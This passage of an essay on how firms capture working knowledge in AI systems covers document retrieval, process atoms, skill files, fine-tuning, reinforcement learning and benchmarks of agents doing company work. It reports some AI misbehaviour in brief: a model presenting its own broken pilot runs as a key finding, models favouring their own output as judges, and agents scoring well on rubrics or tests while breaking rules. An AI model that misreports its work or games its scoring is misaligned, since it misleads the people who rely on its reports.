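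In *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) defended and restated the theory. They placed tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum, which leaves more room for the engineers to have captured only part of the baker's skill. Chatterji and colleagues avoid the dispute because they say they need only the weaker claim that a product can give knowledge a lasting form and set off further learning elsewhere. That claim is enough for their spiral as a whole, but embedding also requires part of the chefs' tacit knowledge to end up in the machine.

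The critique does not apply unchanged to AI systems. Matsushita's engineers had to specify every movement of the machine, whereas a language model can vary its words with the situation. Customers' messages became markedly friendlier after the support workers got their assistant, so at least some of the suggested phrases suited the people who received them, and polite conversation is among the most polimorphic kinds of work. However, the workers did not use most of the suggestions. The published results are compatible both with the view that the assistant had learned the top performers' skill and with the view that it was a prosthesis that worked because a person chose when to use it.

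### When the output is enough

A firm may not care which reading is right, just as people who buy a bread machine want good bread and don't mind that the machine lacks a baker's understanding. Ribeiro and Collins accept that the machine works. Collins recounts a similar case from chess. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that grandmasters see the board as a whole in a way they cannot fully explain, and he predicted that no computer would ever beat one. Computers won without this tacit knowledge, by calculating a few moves further ahead and estimating the strength of the resulting positions.

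This reply is strong, and it fits a test of absorption based on performance, but its strength depends on how easily someone can judge the output. In chess, the rules determine who has won, and a support customer can usually tell whether the software works again. Bread is harder to judge. Collins maintains that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Someone has to supply that standard. A model can learn last year's standard from labelled examples, but it needs new labels when customers' expectations change.

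Judging whether the mismatched invoice was handled correctly takes much the same knowledge as handling it. A payment can look correct in every field and still fail to reflect what the buyer's predecessor agreed by telephone.

The output may also depend partly on people the firm has not counted. Ribeiro and Collins listed who did what before and after the machine arrived, and the same method would work for an AI system. A firm could record which suggestions its staff reject, what they change and whom they call, and then check how good the results are when nobody steps in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure how closely workers followed the assistant, but not how well it would have done alone, because a worker read every suggestion before it reached a customer.

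## How a company's working practice is put into AI systems

A firm can put what it wants an AI system to know in text that the model reads while it works, or train it into the model's weights. *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026), a Microsoft guide for developers, recommends starting with text, which is cheap, needs no training run and gives results in minutes. Text is also easy to read and change, but it holds only what a person or a system has put into words. Through training, a model can learn choices that nobody has explained, but it keeps making them after the firm has changed its mind.

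### An invoice EUR 180 above its order

A procurement example from researchers at SAP Signavio, which makes software for managing business processes, helps to compare the routes. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, describe an agent that has to match invoices with purchase orders. The knowledge it needs is in five places:

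- A process diagram sends mismatched invoices to a step called "invoice clarification".
- Under a standard operating procedure, price deviations below EUR 250 are acceptable for preferred suppliers.
- Under a procurement policy, deviations involving medical equipment always go to compliance review, whatever the amount.
- The manual for the accounting system explains where to find a supplier's risk class.
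- A help article explains that, in one subsidiary, the responsible procurement specialist depends on the plant and not on the type of product.

Suppose a preferred supplier sends an invoice EUR 180 above its order. The agent should accept the difference if the goods are office chairs, but send the invoice to compliance if they are infusion pumps. Even a very capable model cannot work this out from general knowledge, because another firm could sensibly have chosen a limit of EUR 50.

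### Retrieval from company documents

The simplest method is to let the agent look things up in the firm's documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits these documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a request comes in, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. The model then reads those passages along with the request. The knowledge stays in the documents and a searchable index, so people can read the sources and check which passages the agent received. They can update the system by replacing a document and refreshing the index.

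This method finds passages that resemble the request, but a rule that applies to every purchase may not resemble a request for any particular one. Today's agents can search several times and open whole documents, which helps, but they still need some indication that a rule might exist.

Retrieval also misses whatever the documents leave out. Avini and Trez (2026), in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, argue that much of what decides how a firm acts is in chat threads, voice notes and fragments of meetings. A firm could index those too, but the index would then include guesses, jokes and decisions reversed the next day, which the agent would have to tell apart from the rules.

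### Process atoms

A firm can break long documents into single rules beforehand instead of searching them for each case. Kirchdorfer and colleagues call such a rule a process atom. Each atom has a name, a reference to its source, and a content field covering when the rule applies, what to do, and why the rule exists. One of their examples requires every purchase requisition (an employee's request to buy something) to have a valid cost centre, so that the firm can trace its spending to a responsible unit.

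The firm builds and uses the store in these steps:

1. Software extracts candidate atoms from policies, procedures and other sources, and tags them with terms such as "procurement" or "purchase requisition".
2. A program called the Global Curator checks that each candidate contains one clear rule, then compares it with the existing atoms to find duplicates and conflicts.
3. A human expert reviews the proposed changes and accepts, edits or rejects them.
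4. When an agent starts a task, it sends a description of the case, such as the supplier, the amount and the subsidiary.
5. A retriever narrows the atoms by their tags, selects the relevant ones and adds them to what the agent reads.

The tags matter because two subsidiaries may have rules with nearly identical wording, and only the tag shows which subsidiary each rule belongs to. The stated purpose helps people spot outdated rules. If the rule that delays a supplier's payments by a week mentioned the old fraud that prompted it, someone could see that the reason no longer applied.

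Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested the idea on purchase requisitions, which come before invoice matching. They wrote nine documents for an imaginary company, five about procurement and four from other departments as distractors, and put 11 rules in the procurement documents. They also wrote ten employee requests, some straightforward, some that broke one rule, and some that required the agent to combine several rules. The agent had to create the requisition with the right material, quantity and supplier, or refuse.

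The experiment compared an agent with no company knowledge, one that retrieved the five closest passages, and one that received process atoms. Each agent handled each request four times with each of two models. The table shows how often the results complied with the company's rules.

| What the agent received | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company knowledge | 30% | 30% |
| Five retrieved passages | 70% | 80% |
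| Process atoms | 88% | 95% |

The agent with retrieval failed on rules that applied generally. When an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, it created the requisition, because the cost-centre rule was in a finance policy that did not resemble the request. The agent with atoms received the rule. Most of its remaining errors were refusals of compliant requests, which the researchers traced to an atom whose conditions were too broad. An expert reviewing that atom might have caught the error, although people who review hundreds of atoms will miss some errors.

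The results favour atoms, but the test was small. Each percentage is based on 40 runs of the same ten requests, so atoms beat retrieval by only six runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are much less capable than those firms can use now. The researchers also didn't test an agent that read all nine documents, because they considered this unrealistic in a large enterprise, though it would be the obvious approach for a company with only nine documents.

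A deeper limit is that the researchers wrote the rules first and derived every correct answer from them, so the test measured how well an agent finds and applies rules that are already complete in writing. In a real firm, an atom can record the telephone agreement about full pallets only if somebody mentions it. The atoms are also just added context, which the agent can misread or ignore, rather than formal constraints on what it does.

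### Skill files

A skill file is a written procedure that an agent loads when a task requires it. It might cover the whole job of settling a mismatched invoice, including which system to open first and when to write to the buyer, whereas an atom holds only one rule. A skill file is ordinary text, so people can read and edit it, but if several teams keep their own copies, each copy needs the same edit.

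Software can now write and improve these files. In an example from Microsoft, a support agent's test score rose from 0.60 to 0.92 after an optimiser changed its prompt, skills and tools, without retraining. The optimiser used the test's criteria to choose its changes, so the gain may overstate how much better the agent would serve customers. SkillOpt, a method from Microsoft Research, guards against this by keeping an edit only when it raises the score on tasks held back from the editing. Across six benchmarks, the resulting skill files raised a leading model's accuracy by more than 20 points over having none.

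SkillOpt complicates the division between readable text and unspoken skill. The optimiser tries different wordings and keeps those that work, so the file may state something that no employee had ever put into words. This is extraction, in Chatterji and colleagues' terms. The process depends on scored tasks, which the benchmarks supplied, whereas a firm has to decide for itself what counts as a well-settled invoice.

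### Process mining

Process mining uses event logs to reconstruct how work was actually done, rather than how procedures prescribe it. Each line of a log records a case number, an activity and a time. The software groups the lines by case, sorts them by time and counts how often each activity follows another. It uses these counts to draw a map of the workflow, much as Pentland and colleagues turned invoice records into a network of actions.

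The map might show that most mismatched invoices go straight from "mismatch flagged" to "payment released", while the others pass through "clarification". If the log also records the amounts, the suppliers' status and the type of goods, an analyst can look for the condition that separates the two paths. She may find a cutoff close to the official limit of EUR 250, and also that staff regularly accept mismatches of EUR 300 from one supplier, which no document mentions.

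The map is stored in the mining software, outside any AI model. People can read it, and they update it by running the analysis on newer logs. To use it with an agent, someone has to turn it into rules, skill files or tests. Kirchdorfer and colleagues list traces of past work as a possible source of process atoms, but their prototype extracted atoms only from PDF documents.

The map leaves out anything the log did not record, so a payment that someone cleared after an unrecorded phone call may appear to have cleared without anyone's involvement. Analysts also usually hide rare sequences to make the map legible. An agent built from this simplified map will lack the exceptions that make up much of what a firm needs its experienced staff to handle.

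### Fine-tuning on past cases

The remaining knowledge may be in past decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train an existing model further on pairs of inputs and approved outputs. For example, an input could be an invoice with its order, and the output the decision staff made. The customer support model and the Finnish accounting firm's bookkeeping model both learned from past cases in broadly this way.

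Microsoft's Copilot Tuning service adapts models to tasks such as writing and summarising a company's documents. According to Microsoft, the system first converts the chosen documents into plain text with one statement per line. It then prepares the data and trains the model in a way that depends on the task, and tests the output against criteria the organisation sets.

Nobody can read the EUR 250 limit directly from the trained weights. The firm can test the model with invented invoices and see where its answer changes, but the rules the model has learned may differ from the firm's. If the past cases include deviations of EUR 210 and EUR 290 but nothing in between, the model could have placed the limit anywhere between them. If medical mismatches were rare, or the records did not identify the goods as medical, it may not have learned the compliance rule at all.

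NVIDIA, whose chips and software many firms use for training, warns that models fine-tuned on small datasets learn to mimic answers without learning how to reach them. These models often struggle with cases unlike those in the training data, and good examples of every unusual case are expensive to collect. Examples have an advantage over written rules because they can include habits that staff never mentioned, such as accepting EUR 300 from one supplier, but they also include the staff's mistakes.

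In its preview version, Copilot Tuning trains an agent on a snapshot of the selected documents. Microsoft warns administrators that the snapshot does not reflect later changes to the originals, so they must retrain the agent to bring in a revised policy. The snapshot also keeps the permissions that applied at the time of tuning.

### Reinforcement learning with private tests

Reinforcement learning suits work whose rules are hard to state, because it needs only a way to score attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs an approved answer for every training case. Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry* recommends a related method, reinforcement fine-tuning, for organisation-specific decision rules that are hard to capture in prompts.

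The firm first builds a practice environment, which reproduces a workflow and the tools and data the agent may use. Microsoft compares it to a flight simulator. The firm also writes a rubric, a scored definition of a good result. For the invoice agent, the environment might contain old invoices and a dummy payment system. The rubric might award points for making the right decision, sending medical equipment to compliance, and not questioning the buyer unnecessarily.

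One common training method, known as GRPO, then works roughly as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same invoice several times, with some variation between attempts.
2. A program, or a person, scores each attempt against the rubric.
3. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
4. After many rounds, the engineers test the agent on invoices that it has not practised on.

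Ordinary training of this kind learns from the agent's actions and ignores the replies that come back from its tools. ECHO, another method from Microsoft Research, uses both:

L = L_GRPO(actions) + λ · CE(replies)

Here L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The first term comes from the scored actions. CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the model predicted the replies, and λ sets how much those predictions count. In one recorded episode, 4,659 of the 5,247 tokens (pieces of text) that the model could learn from were replies. ECHO roughly doubled the success rate on unseen tasks in TerminalBench-2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Training can collapse if λ is too high, as happened to one model at 0.05, though it was stable at 0.005.

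This may matter for routines, because each person's part in a routine depends on how the others respond. An agent trained with ECHO might learn that the warehouse's first reply tends to leave out the second site. But it can learn only from the replies in its practice environment, and a simulated warehouse supervisor gives the answers its designer thought of. Colleagues also respond far less predictably than command-line tools do.

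The agent's new behaviour is in its weights, which people cannot read, but they can read the rubric and the environment. These may be the firm's most explicit account yet of what it wants from the routine. Training does not reward the agent for learning anything the rubric leaves out. If nobody thought to score how long a supplier will wait for its money, the agent could get full marks while holding every doubtful payment for a month.

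The benefit also varies with the task. Scale AI, which sells such systems to companies, reports in *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* that a trained agent turned questions into correct database queries 46.9 per cent of the time, against 21.9 per cent for the best untrained model. The gap was much smaller on legal reasoning, at 83.6 per cent against 79.6.

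### Memory that agents write

An agent can also keep notes in a file or database. After a case, it records what it did, what a person corrected and what it should do next time. It searches these notes when a similar case arrives. Some systems also link related notes. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes a preview feature that turns real conversations into reusable skills.

The notes are the only one of these stores that grows as a by-product of the work. If the buyer tells the agent about the agreement on full pallets, it can be in the agent's memory within seconds. The notes are usually readable, but after a few thousand cases probably nobody reads them. They cover only the cases that passed through the agent, so they miss how people handled the rest.

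An agent's notes can also record errors as successes. For example, an agent might accept an overcharge from a supplier, which has no reason to complain. If the agent records the lack of complaint as approval, its notes will serve as a precedent for accepting the next overcharge.

Separate memories create another problem, because an invoice agent and a payment agent may learn different versions of the same rule. Kirchdorfer and colleagues warn that separate memories become new silos. They propose treating repeated corrections as suggestions for the shared store, with a person approving each suggestion. Similarly, Microsoft's optimiser never automatically changes an agent in live use. According to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026), experts can now rate and comment on records of an agent's work, and their comments feed into later improvements.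 NotCo's chefs marked its recipes in much the same way, and both methods need people who can recognise a bad result.

### The limit falls to EUR 100

Suppose the firm lowers the limit for preferred suppliers from EUR 250 to EUR 100. The chairs that came in EUR 180 over their order should now go to clarification instead of passing automatically, and the infusion pumps should still go to compliance. Kirchdorfer and colleagues use this change of limit to explain what a shared memory must be able to do, but they did not test the change. The table shows what would happen to the chairs under each route, inferred from how the route works.

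| Route | What happens just after the change | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | The agent follows the new limit if it finds the new text, but an old copy may turn up | Replace every copy and refresh the index |
| Process atoms | All connected agents receive the new limit | Approve one edit and check for local variants |
| Skill files | Agents that load the edited file follow it | Find and edit every copy |
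| Process mining | The map still shows the old practice | Wait for new cases, or write the new rule by hand |
| Fine-tuning | The model probably goes on accepting the invoice | Correct the examples and retrain |
| Reinforcement learning | The agent accepts the invoice if it learned the number, but not if it learned to look the number up | Change the rubric, then retrain if necessary |
| Agent-written memory | Old approvals may compete with the new rule | Mark or delete the outdated notes |

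When an invoice limit changes, past records become a particular problem for methods that learn from them. If the number of invoices is steady, then a month after the change, about eleven-twelfths of a one-year log will still date from before it. Retraining a model on the whole log would mostly teach it the old decisions again. The firm has to remove or relabel the affected cases, which takes someone who knows which decisions depended on the limit and which were made for other reasons.

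An outdated rubric can do more damage than an outdated model. If the rubric still awards points for accepting a deviation of EUR 180, further training will push the agent back towards the old decision while its test scores look excellent.

A firm can avoid some of this by combining the routes, keeping limits, names and responsibilities in text and using training for abilities that change more slowly, such as reading a badly scanned delivery note or noticing that a supplier's explanation makes no sense. A practice environment where the limit varies from case to case would reward an agent for looking it up. A firm could also put the new limit in the instructions of a model that has already learned the old one, but it would have to test whether the instruction overrides the trained habit.

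Even the routes that follow the new rule at once leave open whether the lower limit applies to orders that the firm placed before the change. A clerk would probably ask. Replacing 250 with 100 in the right atom does not answer the question, so unless somebody writes down the answer, the agent has to ask or guess.

### Frontier Tuning

A commercial service that Microsoft announced in June 2026 combines several of these routes. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a managed reinforcement learning environment that uses a company's content, processes, terminology and workflows to produce tuned models and skills, along with the software that coordinates them. The agents practise with simulated tools so that training does not disturb live systems, and only people with access to the underlying data can use a model built from it. The service began as a private preview, in which Microsoft's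 engineers helped customers define the task, set the tests and run the training.

In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wrote that the most valuable data is the trace of real work, meaning the steps, decisions and actions through which an organisation gets things done. He told customers that with Frontier Tuning, "your institutional knowledge becomes part of the model", and that it stays theirs. This raises separate questions about who controls a trained system.

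The dairy company Land O'Lakes comes closest to a test of this promise. According to Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026), the company adapted a Microsoft model to automate tasks in formulating its butter. The training material included thousands of internal documents and the Teams messages and emails employees wrote as part of the process. Coordination between colleagues is most likely to leave a trace in messages like these.

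Land O'Lakes found the adapted model more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ten times as cost-efficient, according to a Microsoft product manager cited by Bersin, whose company is a commercial partner of Microsoft. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* repeats the cost figure and gives the same one for the consultancy McKinsey. These results do not show whether the model learned how the employees worked together or mainly the facts about butter in their messages.

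In Microsoft's own human resources department, the share of tasks an AI system completed successfully rose from 13 to 87 per cent after tuning, according to the executive in charge of employee experience. Microsoft did not publish the number or type of tasks, or what the system could look up before the tuning. If the untuned system had no access to the department's policies, giving it the right documents might have produced much of the gain.

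Later results cover narrower tasks and are easier to interpret. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning* reports that a tuned model for AT&T analysed 5G networks at one-fiftieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and did better on tests held back from training. At Alaska Airlines, a tuned model classified aircraft reports with 91 per cent accuracy, also better than GPT-6.1 Sol. At Woven by Toyota, a tuned model fixed code to meet MISRA, a set of programming rules widely used for cars. It produced ready-to-use fixes at the first attempt in 44 per cent of the cases where leading general models' fixes had needed human rework.

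These are the company's own figures, but they make it plausible that training on a firm's material can produce a cheaper and better model for a well-defined task. For the six tests of absorption, they are mostly evidence about ordinary cases. They do not show how the tuned models fit in with the steps other people carry out, or how well the models would perform once the experts who set the tests had left.

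Other claims are still plans. The accounting firm EY said in June that it would give a tuned tax agent to 75,000 professionals, a figure that reflects EY's confidence more than the agent's quality. Microsoft also wrote that the system improves with each interaction, but its own research group is more cautious about what happens when conditions change. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning Research and Applied Science* lists, among the challenges the group is working on, how to evaluate and guarantee that a system stays robust when the cases it meets differ from those it learned from. A small example is a EUR 180 invoice that was acceptable last month but is not acceptable now.

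## How well AI agents do company-specific work

An agent can know the current limit for an invoice and still break a company rule, because its actions can trigger other changes in the business software. For example, approving a payment might change a supplier's risk class, which might mean the next order needs a second signature. Staff who have used the system for years expect such changes, but a newly installed agent may receive only a message that the payment went through.

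### Workflows the agent cannot see

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this problem using a practice version of ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage equipment, user accounts and support requests. It contained invented data, more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are chains of automatic steps triggered by changes in the database. The agents worked through software tools and could not see the workflows.

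In one example, an agent has to assign two more items of equipment to a user whose security clearance is just high enough for both. The first assignment gives the user more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level. That triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the user now has. The agent gets a success message for each assignment and sees no sign that anything went wrong.

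Fifty of the benchmark's 234 tasks asked agents to complete a whole job, in about 13 steps on average. Gupta and colleagues measured how often the agents reached the goal, and how often they did so without breaking a rule:

clean success rate = (1/N) Σ G × (1 − V)

N is the number of tasks. G is 1 if the agent reached the goal or correctly recognised that it was impossible, and V is 1 if the agent broke any rule.

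Each model worked under two conditions. In one, it received only the replies from its tools. In the other, it also received an audit log showing the old and new values of every database entry that had changed, including those changed by the hidden workflows. The logs could be long. In one example, a single update produced 88 entries across four tables.

| Model | Reached the goal, replies only | Clean success, replies only | Reached the goal, with log | Clean success, with log |
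|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 of the 50 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of those 16. A manager who checked only whether the job was done would have missed these violations. With the log, the model reached the goal in 29 tasks, 15 of them without breaking a rule.

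In other tasks, the models had to predict which entries an action would change, and they tended to miss side effects in other tables. Gupta and colleagues also attribute 73.5 per cent of errors to models confusing the readable names of people or things with their database identifiers. A clerk who works with the same system every day would soon stop making that mistake.

These models are about a year old and much weaker than today's, so the scores are out of date. The test was also hard for reasons that had little to do with the agents' ability to learn. They never saw the text of the workflows, which a firm could have given them, and they could not practise on the system first. A new employee might also have done badly under those conditions.

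Better models will still have this problem, because an agent can't work out from general ability alone what a particular firm has programmed its software to do. Gupta and colleagues propose that agents learn to predict the effects of their actions and try small actions to test their predictions. ECHO, the Microsoft method that trains an agent to predict its tools' replies, partly does this. But the replies in this test left out the side effects, so an agent would need the audit logs to learn about them. Many firms restrict access to such logs or find them expensive to keep.

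### Simulated projects and clients' files

Other tests give the agent everything it needs but spread it across many files. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), professionals spent five to ten days working through simulated projects, from the first plan to documents ready for the customer. Professionals then wrote 480 tasks that depended on the files from those 33 projects. Each task would take an experienced person an hour or two. In January 2026 the best of eight models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt.

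By the middle of the year, models were doing well on some office tasks, although the tests differ, so their results cannot be compared directly. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five runs. On this measure, Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8 per cent of Toloka's enterprise tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.1 per cent.

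Repeated runs matter because a capability has to be reliable. If all the tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, a 57.8 per cent rate of success on all five runs would correspond to about 90 per cent on each run (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). That would be impressive for a single attempt, but it would mean about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 invoices. In practice, tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent probably handles some almost perfectly and fails others nearly every time. A firm could safely delegate the first group if it knew which tasks were in it.

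An agent can find the right file and still give incomplete advice. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on 50 simulated tax cases with 1,789 files between them. In one case, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly replied that on either date she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of the gain, because she would have lived there for two of the previous five years. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through and she had to start again. A good adviser would have warned her without being asked.

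The deadline follows from general tax law and one date in Anna's file, so the agent's mistake was a lapse of professional judgement rather than a gap in its knowledge of a particular firm. Most tests of office work mix professional judgement and firm-specific knowledge in this way.

Many of these benchmarks also rank models without establishing whether anyone would accept the work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks in four scenarios. Graders compare models' outputs in pairs and combine the results into an Elo rating, a relative score also used in chess. Because the rating is relative, the top model could still fall short of what an employer expects.

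### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, graded models against the standard it sets for its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

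In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored AI outputs using a rubric of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65 per cent. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it.

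The errors were of very different kinds. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher in any organisation should have caught this mistake.

Fable 5.1's mistake was more specific to Epoch. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, it produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. House style is partly tacit knowledge, the kind a model should in theory pick up from examples. In this case a leading model did not, though it had only read the examples, not trained on them.

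*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November with newer models. People again graded the work by hand against the staff standard, and none of the six models met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, where Fable 5.2 has a record score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). General scores were therefore a poor guide to which model would do better at Epoch's work.

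Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Like the models, a contractor comes from outside, with professional skill but little knowledge of the firm's history. An agent at this level could therefore be valuable to a firm without having absorbed any of its routines.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a warning for firms that plan to have one model check another. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers tests on freelance projects, describes a similar problem. A judge has to open the project and inspect the geometry to catch a faked 3D image, and an AI judge that cannot operate the software reliably will not do so.

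The finding that no model met the standard on any task is less damning than it sounds. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the trial, and now partly automates it, because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. The standard is also what Epoch expects of its staff, who may not meet every point of it every time. The gap may close soon, as Anthropic's leading model gained about 17 points between the two rounds, if they are comparable.

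A more basic problem for judging absorption is that every model in the trial received Epoch's context, so nobody can tell how much that context helped. One person could finish each task alone, so the tasks did not test coordination either.

### Ford's quality checks

Ford's use of AI for quality control is a company-wide but much less controlled test. In June 2026 Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said that Ford had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it the company's design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Ford spent three years bringing in 350 veteran engineers, a mix of former employees, new hires and promoted staff, to fix the resulting problems, according to Quartz (2026).

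According to The Next Web (2026), Poon's explanation was that experienced people had left before they could pass their knowledge on to the systems. He was vague about why they had left. TechSpot adds that much of this knowledge was undocumented and came from working through successive product cycles. For example, a design requirement might state how much water a door seal has to keep out, but an engineer who has worked on three versions of the door may also know which corner tends to leak.

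This fits the theory that documents hold only pieces of a routine. Ford is one of several firms that have rehired people after automating their work, but it still uses AI. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI had been an important part of the company's quality gains, as Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Ford told Fortune (2026) that AI is a powerful tool that is "only as good as the people using it", and that the specialists work alongside newer staff and teach them.

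It is also unclear how badly the AI performed. *Ford Just Learned AI Isn't Better* quotes Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, on "relying more and more on automated quality systems", but a system can do what its makers promised and still be the wrong thing to rely on. The headline of *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the recalls to AI failures. Yet the database's assessment of one of the news reports found no indication that Ford's two AI inspection systems had malfunctioned, and treated them as part of a successful strategy.

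Around the time of Poon's remarks, Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality, for the first time in 16 years. Ford was also changing many other things, so it is unclear how much the veterans contributed. In early 2023, Ford Authority (2023) listed plans for less complex vehicles, more testing before launch, fewer software bugs and stricter standards for suppliers. *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025) described a campaign that was well under way before Poon spoke. According to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*, Ford also began taking engines apart for inspection every day instead of about once every three months, and says its warranty figures have improved since.

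Ford's record run of recalls is evidence to the contrary, though recalls often concern vehicles that left the factory years earlier. In its statements, the company does not separate the effect of the veteran specialists from any of this. It could have tested that effect better by sending them to some vehicle programmes before others, as happened with the customer-support assistant, and counting the defects each programme missed.

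Executives seldom volunteer that they misjudged a technology, so Poon's account is still good evidence that Ford's managers found the documents insufficient. Ford's experience does not show how much of the missing knowledge the AI could have learned from better records.

### The same model with and without a firm's data

To isolate absorption from general ability, one has to compare the same model with and without the firm's data. A simple measure is the share of the gap to the staff's standard that the data close:

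share closed = (W − B) / (S − B)

B is the model's score without the data, W is its score with them, and S is the score of experienced staff.

Two of the experiments covered so far allow a rough calculation, and both include Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither measured staff, so the calculation assumes a perfect S of 100. In Kirchdorfer and colleagues' purchasing test, process atoms raised compliance from 30 to 95 per cent, which closes 93 per cent of the gap. In World of Workflows, the audit log raised clean successes from 4 to 30 per cent, which closes 27 per cent of the gap.

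The kind of data probably explains part of the difference. In the purchasing test, the agent received the company's rules in writing. In World of Workflows, it received only records of the rules' effects and had to infer the rules from them while doing the job. Most of a firm's operational data are records of this kind, so the second result may be closer to what a firm gets when it connects an agent to its logs. However, the tasks also differed in difficulty, both companies were imaginary, and a current model would probably infer more from the same log.

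The commercial results from Land O'Lakes, Scale AI and Microsoft's human resources department are harder to use as evidence, because in each case either the model changed along with the data or it is unclear what the untuned system could read.

A firm could get a clearer answer by testing four versions of one model on the same recent cases:

- the model as it comes from the supplier
- the model with the firm's documents to read
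- the model after training on the firm's past cases
- the model after training on a similar firm's past cases

If the last two versions did equally well, the training would have taught the model about the trade in general but little about this firm. The fourth version is the hardest to arrange because competitors rarely share their records, but a group with several subsidiaries could do it.

An agent might also learn a firm's routines by doing the work, as clerks do. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. The results suggested that they struggle to do so, but a board game only partly resembles office work, and several stronger models have appeared since.

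### Results against the six tests

| Test of absorption | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Met for some narrow tasks, but not for most of Epoch's work | Epoch partly automates basic charts and found the other tasks below its standard |
| Exceptions | Failed by models of late 2025, uncertain for current ones | Agents broke rules when hidden workflows changed the situation |
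| Fit with other people's steps | Unmeasured | Agents at Epoch and in World of Workflows worked alone |
| Survival when staff leave | Failed at Ford, by its executives' account | Engineers left before passing on what they knew |
| Revision when the firm changes | Unmeasured | World of Workflows kept its rules fixed |
| Acceptance by those affected | Unmeasured | Epoch's graders judged quality, and the tasks involved no conflict of interests |

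Epoch's ban on human help makes the trial more controlled but unlike office work. A good clerk would ask the buyer about a puzzling invoice, but an agent that can't ask anyone has to guess. The ban may therefore make an agent look worse than it would be at work. The trial also doesn't measure how much of colleagues' time an agent's questions would take. An agent that asked the buyer about every other invoice might get them all right and save nobody any time. To measure how well an agent fits in, a firm would have to count the questions it asks and the corrections colleagues make, and compare both with the period before it arrived.

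Researchers could more easily extend the existing tests to measure how well agents revise what they have learned when a rule changes. In World of Workflows, they could let an agent practise until it had learned that a fourth item of equipment lowers a user's clearance, then lower the threshold to two items without telling it. They could then count how many tasks the agent gets wrong before it adjusts.

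## Whether a routine held by a model can still change

An experiment that lowers a threshold without warning would show how quickly an agent adapts to a change someone else has made. Firms also have to change their routines when nobody has announced anything, as suppliers merge, customers want different things, and methods that worked for years gradually stop working. A firm whose agents handle every invoice well is safe only while invoices stay much the same.

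### Variation, selection and search

How routines change is a central question in evolutionary economics. In Nelson and Winter's account, routines work roughly as genes do in biology. They persist because people repeat what they have practised. They vary between firms, and within a firm as people improvise, make mistakes and copy one another. Markets select among them because firms with better routines earn more and can grow.

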